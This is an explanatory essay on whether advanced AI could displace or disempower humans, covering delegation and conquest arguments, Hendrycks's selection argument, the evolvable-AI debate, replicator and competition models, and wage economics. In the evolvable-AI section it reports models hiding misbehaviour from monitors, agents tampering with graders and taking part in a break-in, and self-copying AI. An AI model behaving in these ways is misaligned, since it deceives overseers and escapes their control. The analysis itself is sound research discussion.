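# Whether advanced AI would outcompete humans by speed, scale and integration, and whether it would control military systems

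## The argument and what it claims

One argument that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe is that people could face competitive displacement, in which a more capable competitor takes over a role that both could fill. If AI systems come to make better decisions than people, faster and in far greater numbers, then companies, governments and armies have reason to hand them one job after another. Once those jobs include commanding armed forces, people may be unable to reverse the change. Versions of the argument date back to the 1960s and differ on whether the result would be mass unemployment, a loss of human control over events, or extinction.

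In steps, it runs as follows:

1. AI becomes more capable than people at most decisions.
2. AI is also faster than people, more numerous and better integrated.
3. Competition moves roles to the more capable party.
4. Armed force is among the roles that move.
5. So people lose control of events and cannot take it back.

The conclusion goes further than the premises. Hospital owners employ surgeons who know far more medicine than they do, and still own the hospital. Concluding that people would lose control once AI fills most roles requires assuming that whoever does the work ends up deciding what it is for. The claim that people "cannot take it back" also requires assuming that they could neither overpower the AI systems nor cut off the electricity, repairs and chips those systems depend on. Much of the serious disagreement is about these two assumptions.

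### Models, agents and the three advantages

An AI model is a computer program whose abilities come from training rather than from written rules. In training, developers adjust the numbers inside the model, often many billions of them, until it does well on examples and practice tasks. Inference is running the trained model, for instance to answer a question or write a page of code. Training and inference both use compute, the computing power of the chips on which models run. An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps, using software tools. An agent asked to book a trip to Peru, for example, can search for flights, compare them, fill in the forms and try again if a booking fails.

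The finished model is a file. A company pays for the training once and can then load the file onto as many chips as it can buy or rent.

A speed advantage means doing the same mental work in less time than a person. A translator may need two days for a long lease that a model translates in a minute or two. A scale advantage means running many copies of a capable system at once, with more chips allowing more copies. An insurer cannot train a thousand new claims handlers the morning after a storm, but it can start a thousand more copies of a model if it can get the compute. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that human expertise takes years to train and cannot be copied directly. The writer Holden Karnofsky estimates that hundreds of millions of human-level systems could run at once.

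Speed and scale give different advantages. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person working ten times faster than normal finds it ten times sooner, but ten people searching at the same time find it only a bit sooner. Extra copies of an AI help most with work that can be divided into parts.

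Integration covers how closely many systems share information and act on common plans, and how deeply they are connected to the institutions and machines they operate. A navigation app is integrated in both senses. When phones on one road slow down, the app reroutes thousands of drivers within minutes, which they could never arrange by phoning each other. A delivery firm that has planned its rounds, staffing and promises to customers around the app cannot easily go back to paper maps.

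Speed, scale and integration do not improve a system's judgement. Many fast, connected copies of a system with poor judgement would make the same mistake everywhere at once, so the claim about capability needs its own evidence.

### Three outcomes

Losing an economic role means employers stop paying for human work because AI does it better or more cheaply. This follows from AI's greater capability and competition between employers, without armed force. People could lose their jobs this way and still keep control. In *The Age of Robots*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1993) expected robots to displace human labour so broadly that the average working day would have to shrink to practically nothing. He described a "long, comfortable retirement" for the whole species, paid for by taxes on robot industries. He expected people to keep the vote and deny it to machines, and voters to ensure that robot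 companies had human law built into their software.

Moravec's models for this life included Switzerland and the Gulf oil states, including Saudi Arabia. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), a proposal for taxing AI, draws the opposite lesson from Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela. It argues that a government that lives on oil, or on taxes from AI, does not need its citizens' work and so loses its reason to look after them. It also claims that most people in these countries live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Still, Saudi citizens may have comfortable lives and good health care, but they cannot vote their rulers out. The ruling family held power before the oil money arrived, so the example cannot show whether the money caused this lack of political control.

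People are disempowered when they lose the ability to decide what happens, whether or not they survive. For this to happen, AI would have to outcompete people in management and government as well as in paid work, and control would have to pass to AI along with the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative form, in which people stay rich while AI systems command a growing share of resources and decisions, from an absolute form, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set a stricter test for permanent disempowerment, under which people must have lost both meaningful influence over the course of civilisation and every realistic way of restoring it. Delegation alone does not meet that test, they write, because people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions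 that can revise the arrangement. The premise about armed force matters most here, because loyal soldiers give a government a way to regain control that it would otherwise lack.

An argument for extinction needs a good deal more. People live in scattered places and under very different conditions, so Sienicki and Sienicki ask anyone who predicts extinction to explain why intervention, adaptation and plain survival would all fail. Human weakness alone doesn't explain this. One objection in AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, a catalogue by a research group that studies the future of AI, is that powerful countries arguably control weaker ones without wiping them out. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems could outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people can no longer afford necessities. They call extinction by this route plausible,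 which is a weaker claim than calling it likely. AI systems could also kill people deliberately, but that argument requires a premise about what the systems want.

### Delegation and conquest

AI could end up in most roles either because people delegated them or because AI systems took them. Delegation here means handing an AI system a decision that people could have kept. This can happen without any system being hostile. For example, a firm might let AI choose its suppliers because the results improve, and its rivals must then do the same or lose customers. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on any coordinated power-seeking by AI. They argue that economies and states have served people tolerably well because those institutions needed people's work and cooperation, and that this pressure disappears once machines can supply both.

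Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician whose bombs killed three people, made an earlier version of this argument. He wrote that people would drift into such dependence on machines' decisions that turning the machines off "would amount to suicide", without anyone handing over power on purpose or machines seizing it. The computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) reprinted the passage in *Why the future doesn't need us* and reluctantly admitted that he saw some merit in its reasoning.

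People could delegate a great many decisions to AI and lose little if every system did what its users intended and the users kept choosing sensibly. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each system faithful to its designers' intentions is not sufficient, because the companies and governments that give the instructions also face competition, and those that insist on human involvement fall behind those that do not. Whether that pressure is strong enough to override what nearly everyone wants is an empirical question, and Kulveit and colleagues mostly propose mechanisms for the pressure rather than measure it.

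Conquest means that AI systems take power that people did not hand over. It requires conflicting goals, since a system whose goals match people's has no reason to fight them for control, but it does not require hatred. Sienicki and Sienicki, summarizing the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, describe highly capable systems that favor controlling resources because doing so helps with some other objective, and they add that not every capable AI must behave this way. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual accounts, places Carlsmith and Bostrom among the writers who describe a rapid seizure of control.

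A conflict of goals between AI systems and people would be harder to contain if the AI systems outnumbered people. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, compared a world where machines do virtually all the important thinking to one with ten bad employees for every human being. Social arrangements could in principle thwart them, but Christiano's best guess was that the more numerous group would get what it wanted.

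The forum post *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* argues that being slightly but consistently better at decisions is enough for conquest. It offers a calculation from competitive gaming, which assumes that every 1,500 rating points triple a player's odds of winning. A player rated 14,000 who joins a game at the 2,000 level is eight such steps ahead, so the odds are 3⁸, or 6,561 to 1. But eight steps is an enormous lead, and at one step the weaker side still wins one game in four. A slight edge becomes decisive only over many contests. A side that wins 55 per cent of the time is almost certain to be ahead after a thousand equal and independent rounds. Business competition somewhat resembles such a series, but a war, which may be decided by one or two battles, resembles it much less.

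### Loss of control through inferiority

The closest published relative of the numbered argument is AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, which Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart wrote in 2024. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of extinction or of a comparably permanent loss.) It has five steps:

1. AI systems will become much more competent than people at making decisions.
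2. People will therefore probably allocate most decisions to AI systems, wherever competence matters.
3. AI systems will also often be able to make decisions that nobody meant to give them, because their better decision-making lets them manipulate situations.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, people will lose control of the future.
5. If people do not control the future, it will be bad by human values.

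AI could be superior in quality of thought, cost or speed. The argument opens with the example of driving, where having a human at the wheel may soon be rare and a disadvantage. A shorter version, in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, omits the step about manipulation, leaving only delegation. It also softens the conclusion, so that a future out of human hands will only "probably" be bad. Neither version mentions armies.

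They illustrate the loss of control with a child monarch, who has full legal authority but cannot use it well because the advisers are so much more competent. AI Impacts quote a modern equivalent from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Interviews and work trials will not help much, because a candidate who means to rob the child can perform as well in them as an honest one.

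Grace, Young and Hart themselves raise the counterargument that people already own software far superior to them, and that owning it does not generally seem to disempower them, even when it makes many "decisions" on their behalf. This is a strong argument about software with a fixed job and results that the owner can check. A driver using a route planner can see whether the car has reached the right address, and a chess program has no say in its owner's affairs. The argument is much weaker for an agent that runs a company for years, because the owner may be no better able to judge its work than Cotra's eight-year-old.

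Another reply, in AI Impacts' shorter version, is that companies are more competent than individuals but do not overpower them. People could keep track of which AI systems deserve trust and make the systems compete for customers. That would help if people can compare the systems' work and the systems do not act together against their users, but close integration would undermine the second condition.

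The same catalogue includes a separate argument from speed, which does not depend on AI having superior judgement. Events might accelerate until people have no time to choose, as a Tetris player loses when the blocks fall too fast. The counterargument it lists is that AI could also speed up the ways people take part.

### Early history

The statistician Irving John Good had set out most of the argument by the mid-1960s. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good observed that linked machines could act as one, while human committees have to communicate by speech. With tight enough links, it would be a matter of definition "whether we had one machine or several". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) added a feedback loop. A machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so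 it could build better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought such a machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", and mentioned only briefly that the human race might become redundant. Moravec's book *Robot* (1999) described how robots could outcompete people. In a passage that Joy quotes, Moravec wrote that after the Panama isthmus rose, northern placental mammals eliminated almost all of South America's marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, superior robots would do the same to people by driving the price of matter, energy and space beyond human reach, though taxes and other government coercion could prevent this, "perhaps for a long while". In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared humanity's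 position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. The book also distinguishes three ways of exceeding the human mind, which *Superintelligence 5* summarises: speed superintelligence does what a person can do but faster, collective superintelligence combines many smaller intellects, and quality superintelligence manages intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all. Others have developed Moravec's comparison with rival species separately, most fully the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who argues that natural selection itself will favour AI over people.

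## When natural selection replaces the less capable competitor

Under natural selection, a type becomes more common when it leaves more copies of itself than its rivals do. In Moravec's example, northern mammals displaced the marsupials without planning to. The evolutionary argument about AI contains two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that selection will act among AI systems, so that some kinds spread at the expense of others. The second is that AI systems will replace people in the same way.

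### What selection requires

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later individuals inherit some of the variation, and some variants leave more copies than others. These conditions don't require genes, and *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies them to web browsers. People downloaded browsers that had tabs and blocked pop-ups, rival companies copied those features, and Internet Explorer lost its users as more pages failed to work in it.

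AI systems vary because several companies sell competing models and customers adapt them with their own instructions and data. Hendrycks expects this variety to last, because armies, firms and households want different things and because a group of different models tends to make fewer errors than a single model.

AI systems also inherit traits, since a copied model file is identical to the original and developers carry methods, data and code over from one model to the next. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that companies also borrow features from rivals, much as bacteria swap genes, and sometimes replace a whole design. Inheritance still occurs, but a useful feature can spread without its inventor winning the market.

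An AI system leaves copies when people run more instances of it or build successors that resemble it. Models that users like attract more chips and investment, so AI meets this condition too. So far, though, people do nearly all the copying, and most of the disagreement with Hendrycks is about how much that matters.

Meeting the three conditions guarantees that selection happens but leaves open which traits it favours. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites, fills that gap. When copies inherit a trait exactly, it reads:

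change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is how much of the trait a system has, w is the number of copies it leaves, and w̄ is the average number of copies. Suppose half of all AI assistants flatter their users, and each flatterer leaves 1.2 copies while each blunt assistant leaves 1. The covariance of z and w is then 0.05 and w̄ is 1.1, so the flatterers' share rises from 50 to about 54.5 per cent. If users tired of flattery, so that flatterers left 1 copy and blunt assistants 1.2, the flatterers' share would fall by the same amount. Whether selection makes AI dangerous therefore depends on the sign of this covariance for traits such as deception and power-seeking.

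### How fast the fitter type spreads

The replicator model describes two types that copy themselves at constant rates. Let x be the share of the fitter type, and suppose it leaves 1 + k copies for every copy the other type leaves. Its odds, x/(1 − x), then multiply by the same factor each period:

xₜ/(1 − xₜ) = (1 + k)ᵗ × x₀/(1 − x₀)

A type with a 1 per cent share has odds of 1 to 99, so it reaches a half share when (1 + k)ᵗ equals 99. With a 5 per cent advantage per quarter, that takes about 94 quarters, or more than 23 years. With a 50 per cent advantage, it takes about 11 quarters, or less than three years. Going from half to 99 per cent takes as long again. The fitter type's share grows slowly at first. With the 5 per cent advantage, it is still only 9 per cent after 47 quarters.

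Real copying is less regular. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulation of 512 users who run AI assistants and sometimes imitate a more successful peer. A user who meets a peer with a payoff one unit higher copies that peer's assistant about 73 per cent of the time. Because users occasionally make mistakes and new variants keep appearing, no type takes over completely, and the population fluctuates around a mixture of types. A rival that copied the winner's advantage would also slow the takeover, because k would shrink.

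The replicator model tracks each type's share of the population, which can shrink while the type's numbers grow. If one type grows by 53 per cent a quarter and the other by 2 per cent, the slower type falls from 99 per cent of the population to below half within three years, even though its numbers keep rising. If the slower type is people, this resembles the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A model in which people die out has to include a resource that people and AI both use up.

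### When one competitor excludes the other

Ecologists call the relevant rule the competitive exclusion principle. As *Leslie Population Models in Predator-prey and Competitive populations* (2024) puts it, two populations that compete for the same resources are unlikely to coexist. The standard mathematical version is the Lotka–Volterra competition model, which *Towards Model Discovery Using Domain Decomposition and PINNs* (2024) gives in a convenient form. With A for the amount of AI and H for the number of people, it becomes:

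dA/dt = A(1 − a₁A − a₂H)

dH/dt = rH(1 − b₁A − b₂H)

The coefficient a₁ measures how much each unit of AI holds back the growth of AI, and b₁ how much it holds back people. a₂ measures how much each person holds back AI, and b₂ how much each person holds back other people. The number r sets how fast the human population responds.

To see who survives, imagine that AI has grown as far as it can without people, which happens when A = 1/a₁. A few people placed in that world would grow at the rate r(1 − b₁/a₁). They increase if b₁ is smaller than a₁ and die out if it is larger. The same reasoning for a little AI in a world full of people compares a₂ with b₂. Together the two comparisons give four outcomes:

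| AI's effect on people | People's effect on AI | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| b₁ < a₁ | a₂ < b₂ | Both persist |
| b₁ > a₁ | a₂ < b₂ | AI excludes people |
| b₁ < a₁ | a₂ > b₂ | People exclude AI |
| b₁ > a₁ | a₂ > b₂ | The side with a large enough head start excludes the other |

Two competitors can both persist when each limits its own growth more than it limits the other's, which usually means that their needs differ. In the 1930s the biologist Georgy Gause grew pairs of single-celled *Paramecium* species together. In one pair, both species ate the same food and one died out, while another pair survived together because one species fed mainly on yeast at the bottom of the tube.

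The rate r does not appear in the table, so fast growth alone does not let one side exclude the other. How far AI can grow matters much more. Suppose AI levels off at 100 units, so that a₁ is 0.01, and b₁ is 0.005. When AI reaches that ceiling, people still grow at half their normal rate, and they persist. If AI instead reaches 1,000 units and each unit still takes as much from people, the factor in brackets falls from 0.5 to −4, and people die out. If a shortage of chips stops AI early, people are safe, because they do not need chips to live. If AI keeps growing until it runs short of land or electricity, people may not be safe, because they need those too.

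Exclusion is less certain than these equations suggest. *Competitive exclusion and coexistence in a model with age-structured resource* (2026) lists extensions that researchers have studied to relax it, including variation between places, time delays and seasons. The equations also treat AI and people purely as rivals, but at present more people means more AI, because people build the chips and pay for the models. AI also helps people live.

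### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, because natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and tends to produce selfish behaviour.

Hendrycks imagines a company that first lets AI draft emails and adverts, with people checking the results. After a year without corrections, the company stops the checks to save money. It then gives the system open-ended goals, a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to do the same lose business to those that do. Hendrycks expects armies to face similar pressure.

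Competition also affects which AI the company picks. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and can also commit some profitable crimes. Customers will more often switch off a system that is easy to remove than an otherwise equal one that is built into daily operations, so the built-in system lasts longer. An agent that gathers money and influence can do more for its owner and so wins more users. None of this requires the AI to want to survive. Hendrycks compares this to the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat both.

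Hendrycks defines selfishness by its effects, so a system is selfish if it increases its own spread, often at others' expense. An AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often selfish by this definition. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, also calls AI selfish when it helps people build more intelligent but less understandable AI. This broad definition makes the conclusion that selection favors selfish AI easier to reach and less alarming. If an employer buys a payroll system that replaces six clerks, the system is selfish in this sense, but that is no reason to expect it to resist being switched off.

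Hendrycks compares the chess computer Deep Blue with later systems as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Engineers could read Deep Blue's rules, but they cannot read AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go and plays far better. The comparison shows that developers will give up transparency for ability. The argument also depends on selection for deception and power-seeking, which the comparison doesn't show.

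Evolution has produced plenty of cooperation, but in lecture slides also titled *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks reviews the reasons for it and argues that none applies to advanced AI. Animals return favours when they will need help later, but an AI far more capable than people would gain nothing from people's help. Animals also help relatives, but people and AI share little inherited information. He also says in the slides that the danger rises with the amount of competition and variation. In the paper, he allows that global coordination could prevent the struggle altogether.

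In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, published on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that Hendrycks reached an extreme conclusion through verbal argument alone. Cowen wrote that evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models, and that a good one should include two assumptions. The first is that people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least early on. The second is that people can use contracts that tie an agent's reward to its results, as employers do, and stop investing in systems that shirk. Both assumptions depend on people being able to judge the work. The first still exposes a real gap in Hendrycks's argument, because we can't determine which traits will spread without considering the preferences of whoever does the selecting.

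### Breeding for docility

Boudry and Friederich build their reply on that point, accepting that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but denying that selfishness follows. They start from philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of Darwinian spaces, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several scales. These include how accurately copies inherit traits, whether small changes have small effects on success, and whether success depends on an individual's own features or on luck. Animals evolving in the wild are a clear case of Darwinian evolution, while empires are a marginal one because they grow and shrink but do not have offspring in any clear sense.

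AI development is a marginal case of natural selection in several ways, because designs change in leaps and features cross between lineages. Boudry and Friederich give the most weight to the fact that intelligent people direct it. Engineers can often predict the effect of a change before making it, and they choose which versions survive.

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated when people control its reproduction. Breeders made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding. This meets all three of Lewontin's conditions and produces the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks shows that selection in this broad sense will act on AI, but then predicts traits that only blind selection tends to produce. Hendrycks had written that the distinction between natural and artificial selection matters little in theory.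 He is right that selection occurs in both cases, but the choice of breeder can reverse the sign of the covariance in the Price equation.

Boudry and Friederich argue that market competition would not necessarily defeat the intentions of AI developers, whom they compare to breeders. Aviation and nuclear power became safer over decades of commercial and national rivalry. Airlines that neglect safety lose passengers, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. They admit that AI has more uses than a reactor, and so more ways to fail, and that engineers understand it less well. But they note that breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, and although some of their experiments went wrong, as when potato varieties turned poisonous, the plants did not become selfish.

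The comparison with airlines works when the buyer suffers from the product's failures. But a firm whose AI breaks the law without getting caught may keep the profit while others bear the harm, so the firm has reason to select for the trait Hendrycks fears. Boudry and Friederich recognise part of this problem. They note that domesticated does not mean safe, since people have bred vicious fighting dogs and a military AI could be both domesticated and lethal. Their argument gives reason to expect that AI will serve its owners, whatever the owners want.

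An AI that understood how people were selecting it might pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. They argue that deception would be a product of natural selection only if it built up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. They set aside deceptive AI that arises in other ways, which is fair in a reply to Hendrycks but does not rule out that danger.

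They agree with Hendrycks that selection could make AI systems dangerous, but only if the systems went feral, meaning that they copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing time and money. The biology review *Getting Back to Nature* describes how domesticated animals and plants return to the wild, even though breeding often leaves them less fit to live there.

### The exchange over evolvable AI

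*Evolvable AI*, a longer warning by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry define evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the standards and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments with nobody in charge. An example of the ecosystem kind is Tierra, a sealed digital world where small programs compete for memory and processing time, and where parasitic programs have evolved.

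Müller and colleagues think that even selective breeding could fail to keep AI under control. Farmers bred animals and crops for milk, fur and grain, which don't help them escape, but developers select AI for intelligence, which could. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that imperfect control selects most strongly for the ability to evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. If a purge removes 99 per cent of a self-copying population, the next generation descends from the 1 per cent that evaded it.

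Boudry answered Müller and colleagues in a PNAS commentary, "Domesticated, not feral", and at greater length in an online essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* Müller and colleagues had pointed to the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents rewrite their own code, as a step towards an ecosystem. In the essay, Boudry replies that the agents reproduce only if they score well on coding tests that people chose. Müller and colleagues also observed that anyone can copy and modify a model that is free to download, so no single breeder is in control. Boudry compares this to medieval farming, in which thousands of people bred crops with no central plan. Their varied tastes made it less likely that every variety would end up with the same traits.

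Boudry adds that decades of selection made chess computers far stronger without making them harder to control, and that AI companies retrain models that appear to deceive. The first point proves little about agents, because a chess computer can only choose moves. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites two cases that count against both points. When researchers heavily penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, the models learned to hide it. In a 2026 test at OpenAI, much of the activity of about 1,200 agents went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in a break-in at another company, Hugging Face. Neither case involved generations of blind selection, so Boudry may be right about evolution but too confident about domestication.

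Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that developers will have to judge complex AI by its behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to rule out. Even a thousand independent tests without a failure are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a system that people use a million times a day would fail about 3,000 times daily. The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions. This ability did not evolve, but it could let evolution begin. Müller and colleagues say that, given the stakes, governments should regulate before the danger is obvious.

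Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that caution can also do harm. Denmark and other countries suspended a COVID vaccine over fears of blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine. Boudry also argues that a model gains nothing by deceiving people, because its future copies do not depend on whether the deception works. That may hold for a single conversation, but it is doubtful for traits that raise test scores or sales, because developers build the next model from models that did well.

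By the end of the exchange, the two sides were close on policy. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-copying agents and thinks some will probably get loose eventually, through accident or malice. They still disagree about how soon that might happen and how bad it would be. Boudry expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with docile AI helping to hunt feral AI.

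Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complain that regulators cannot enforce the line between breeding and ecosystems until someone makes it measurable. They would assess five properties of an AI system:

- whether it can copy itself or start new instances
- whether its instructions, memories or code persist in later versions
- whether it can produce variation, for instance by rewriting itself
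- whether rewards, sales or survival favour some variants
- whether it can reach the outside world through browsers, cloud services or robots

Developers of high-impact agents would keep records of each system's ancestry, and rules would forbid systems from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves unsupervised. Most of these proposed thresholds ban actions rather than set measurable limits, so a regulator would still have to decide how much persistence or variation is too much.

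### A model that includes human choices

In November 2026, Lo and Zhao published a model of the kind that Cowen had asked for. They divide AI into lineages, each a family of copies that share the same weights (the numbers fixed in training) and infrastructure. Each copy either provides a service to people, which Lo and Zhao call aligned behaviour, or uses all its resources for its own growth. Serving people takes a fraction c of those resources. In each generation, a failure hits the whole lineage at once with probability p, and people then choose which copies to restore. They restore an aligned copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s.

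Selection then favours a lineage in which some copies serve people, as insurance against the next failure. If people offer restoration but no other reward, the share of aligned behaviour that grows fastest is:

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1)

Negative results count as 0 and results above 1 count as 1. Here h is the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of people's ability to restore it, and s must be above one half. With a 2 per cent chance of failure and a 5 per cent loss from serving people, selection favours 40 per cent aligned behaviour if people judge perfectly and the lineage cannot restore itself. The figure drops to about 28 per cent if people judge correctly nine times in ten, and to zero if their accuracy falls below about 78 per cent. Even with perfect judgement, it reaches zero once the lineage has about 41 per cent of people's ability to restore it.

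Ordinary rewards work better. If people also give the copies they favour a bonus B, as a fraction of normal resources, selection favours fully aligned behaviour whenever B(2s − 1) is at least c. If people judge correctly nine times in ten and aligned behaviour carries a 5 per cent disadvantage, a bonus of 6.25 per cent is enough. This supports Cowen's view that customers who reward what helps them can keep AI helpful even under strong competition. But judging AI takes effort and everybody shares the benefit, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others.

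Partial alignment may also not be enough. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity helps the human population grow, that self-directed activity harms it, and that both effects increase with the amount of AI per person. If the two effects are equally strong per unit of activity and AI's influence grows without limit, people need more than half of AI activity to be aligned, so the 40 per cent in the example would not save them. Because the model assumes the harm, its result shows what could follow from that harm but is not evidence that self-directed AI would cause it.

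### From rival AI systems to displaced people

The claim that selection acts on AI systems is sound, because people already copy some systems more than others. Selection favours whatever traits those people reward, including traits that merely look good to them. The prediction of selfish, power-hungry AI holds only if owners profit from those traits or AI systems escape human control over copying.

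An AI and a person can be competing ways of getting a task done, even though they are not variants of one species, and employers copy the one that works better. The replicator model then describes the share of the task that AI performs. An obedient AI can take over a job as easily as a selfish one, so people could lose their economic role even if Boudry and Friederich are entirely right. Whether they do depends on prices and on what else people can do, which evolutionary theory does not cover.

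Losing control of AI would be more like a breeder losing the power to choose which animals reproduce. Boudry and Friederich suggest that very intelligent AI would plan its own development instead of undergoing blind selection. They concede that some such cases could loosely be described as AI outcompeting people, but by then people would no longer be choosing which systems to copy. Such planning does not make the result safe. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares blind selection with agents that generate and test their own variants. Self-directed agents adapt faster when learning works well enough, but if their test measures the wrong thing, testing more variants only leads them to the wrong behaviour sooner.

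To drive humans extinct through competition, AI would have to use up something people cannot live without and keep growing after it became scarce. The HUN-REN summary claims that efficient self-copying AI would "sooner or later" divert vital resources from people, but does not estimate how much AI would take or what might stop it first. Boudry's reassurance that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts does not address this risk, because a competitor for land, unlike a parasite, can survive without the rival it pushes out. In a footnote, Boudry mentions a less comforting precedent, the large animals that human hunters drove to extinction, but argues that domesticated AI would oppose feral AI.

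People and AI could also evolve together. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* argues that selection could act on a person and an AI device as a single unit if parents passed copies of their devices' contents on to their children. Mitochondria, the parts of our cells that supply energy, are a biological precedent. They descend from free-living bacteria and now exist in enormous numbers, but they can no longer live or reproduce on their own. People in such a partnership might likewise survive and multiply while making few decisions.

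## Whether people keep a place in an economy with more capable AI

A firm may keep a person in a job that an AI system does better, because the system may cost more than the person or be more profitable to use elsewhere. Economists call the second reason comparative advantage, and many of them rely on it when they argue that AI will not cause mass unemployment.

### Comparative advantage and the wage ceiling

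Suppose a firm needs to write reports and answer letters. In an hour, its AI system can write 20 reports or answer 40 letters, while its clerk, Ana, can write one report or answer 10 letters. The AI is faster at both tasks. But in the time it takes to write one report, the AI could answer only two letters, while Ana could answer ten. Ana therefore has a comparative advantage in letters. If she answers letters for an hour, she saves the AI 15 minutes, enough time to write five more reports.

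Comparative advantage determines which task the firm should give Ana, but not her wage. Her hour saves 15 minutes of the AI's time. If the firm can rent more AI for $2 an hour, those 15 minutes cost 50 cents, and no employer needs to pay Ana more than that for her hour. If chips are so scarce that the AI costs $200 an hour, she could earn up to $50. The forum essay *Why I'm worried about job loss* argues more generally that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks at a fraction of current wages.

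Ana's prospects therefore depend on the price of compute. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, an essay by the economics writer Noah Smith, argues that compute may stay scarce enough to keep people in well-paid work. In Smith's example, a unit of compute can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. If only one unit is available, the most valuable output is $2,200, with the AI doing the engineering and the human seeing the patients, so the human keeps the job even though the AI would be five times as productive in it.

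Technologists often reply that compute will become too cheap for this to matter. Smith answers that a richer society will want more from AI, which will push up the value of compute without limit. He is right that using a chip for one job always means giving up another, but the other job may be worth very little. Once there are enough chips for all the $2,000 engineering jobs, the next unit of compute goes to less valuable work. If that work is worth $2.50 per unit, an employer can replace the human doctor's hour with a fifth of a unit, for 50 cents.

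### Wages when compute keeps growing

In *We Won’t be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo works out where wages would end up if compute kept growing. He assumes that people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, must increase for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality, could stay at its present level without limiting the rest of the economy.

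In Restrepo's model, AI eventually does at least part of the work in every bottleneck, and people either work alongside it or do supplementary work. AI does not leave some bottlenecks entirely to people because compute grows and the supply of human labour does not. Any bottleneck left to people would hold back the whole economy, and the price of that work would rise until using compute there became profitable too. Similarly, a large country that trades two goods with a tiny one may still have to make both itself, because the tiny country cannot supply enough of either.

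Wages in bottleneck work then approach:

wage = A × C

Here C is the compute needed to replicate the most demanding work that a person with that skill does, and A is the value that one unit of compute produces. People who keep supplementary work to themselves earn less than this, because otherwise it would pay to automate their work as well. Labour's share of all income has a ceiling too:

labour's share ≤ H / (Q + H)

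Once the economy's total compute is 99 times the compute needed to replicate all human work, wages make up at most 1 per cent of income. Their share keeps falling towards zero as total compute grows.

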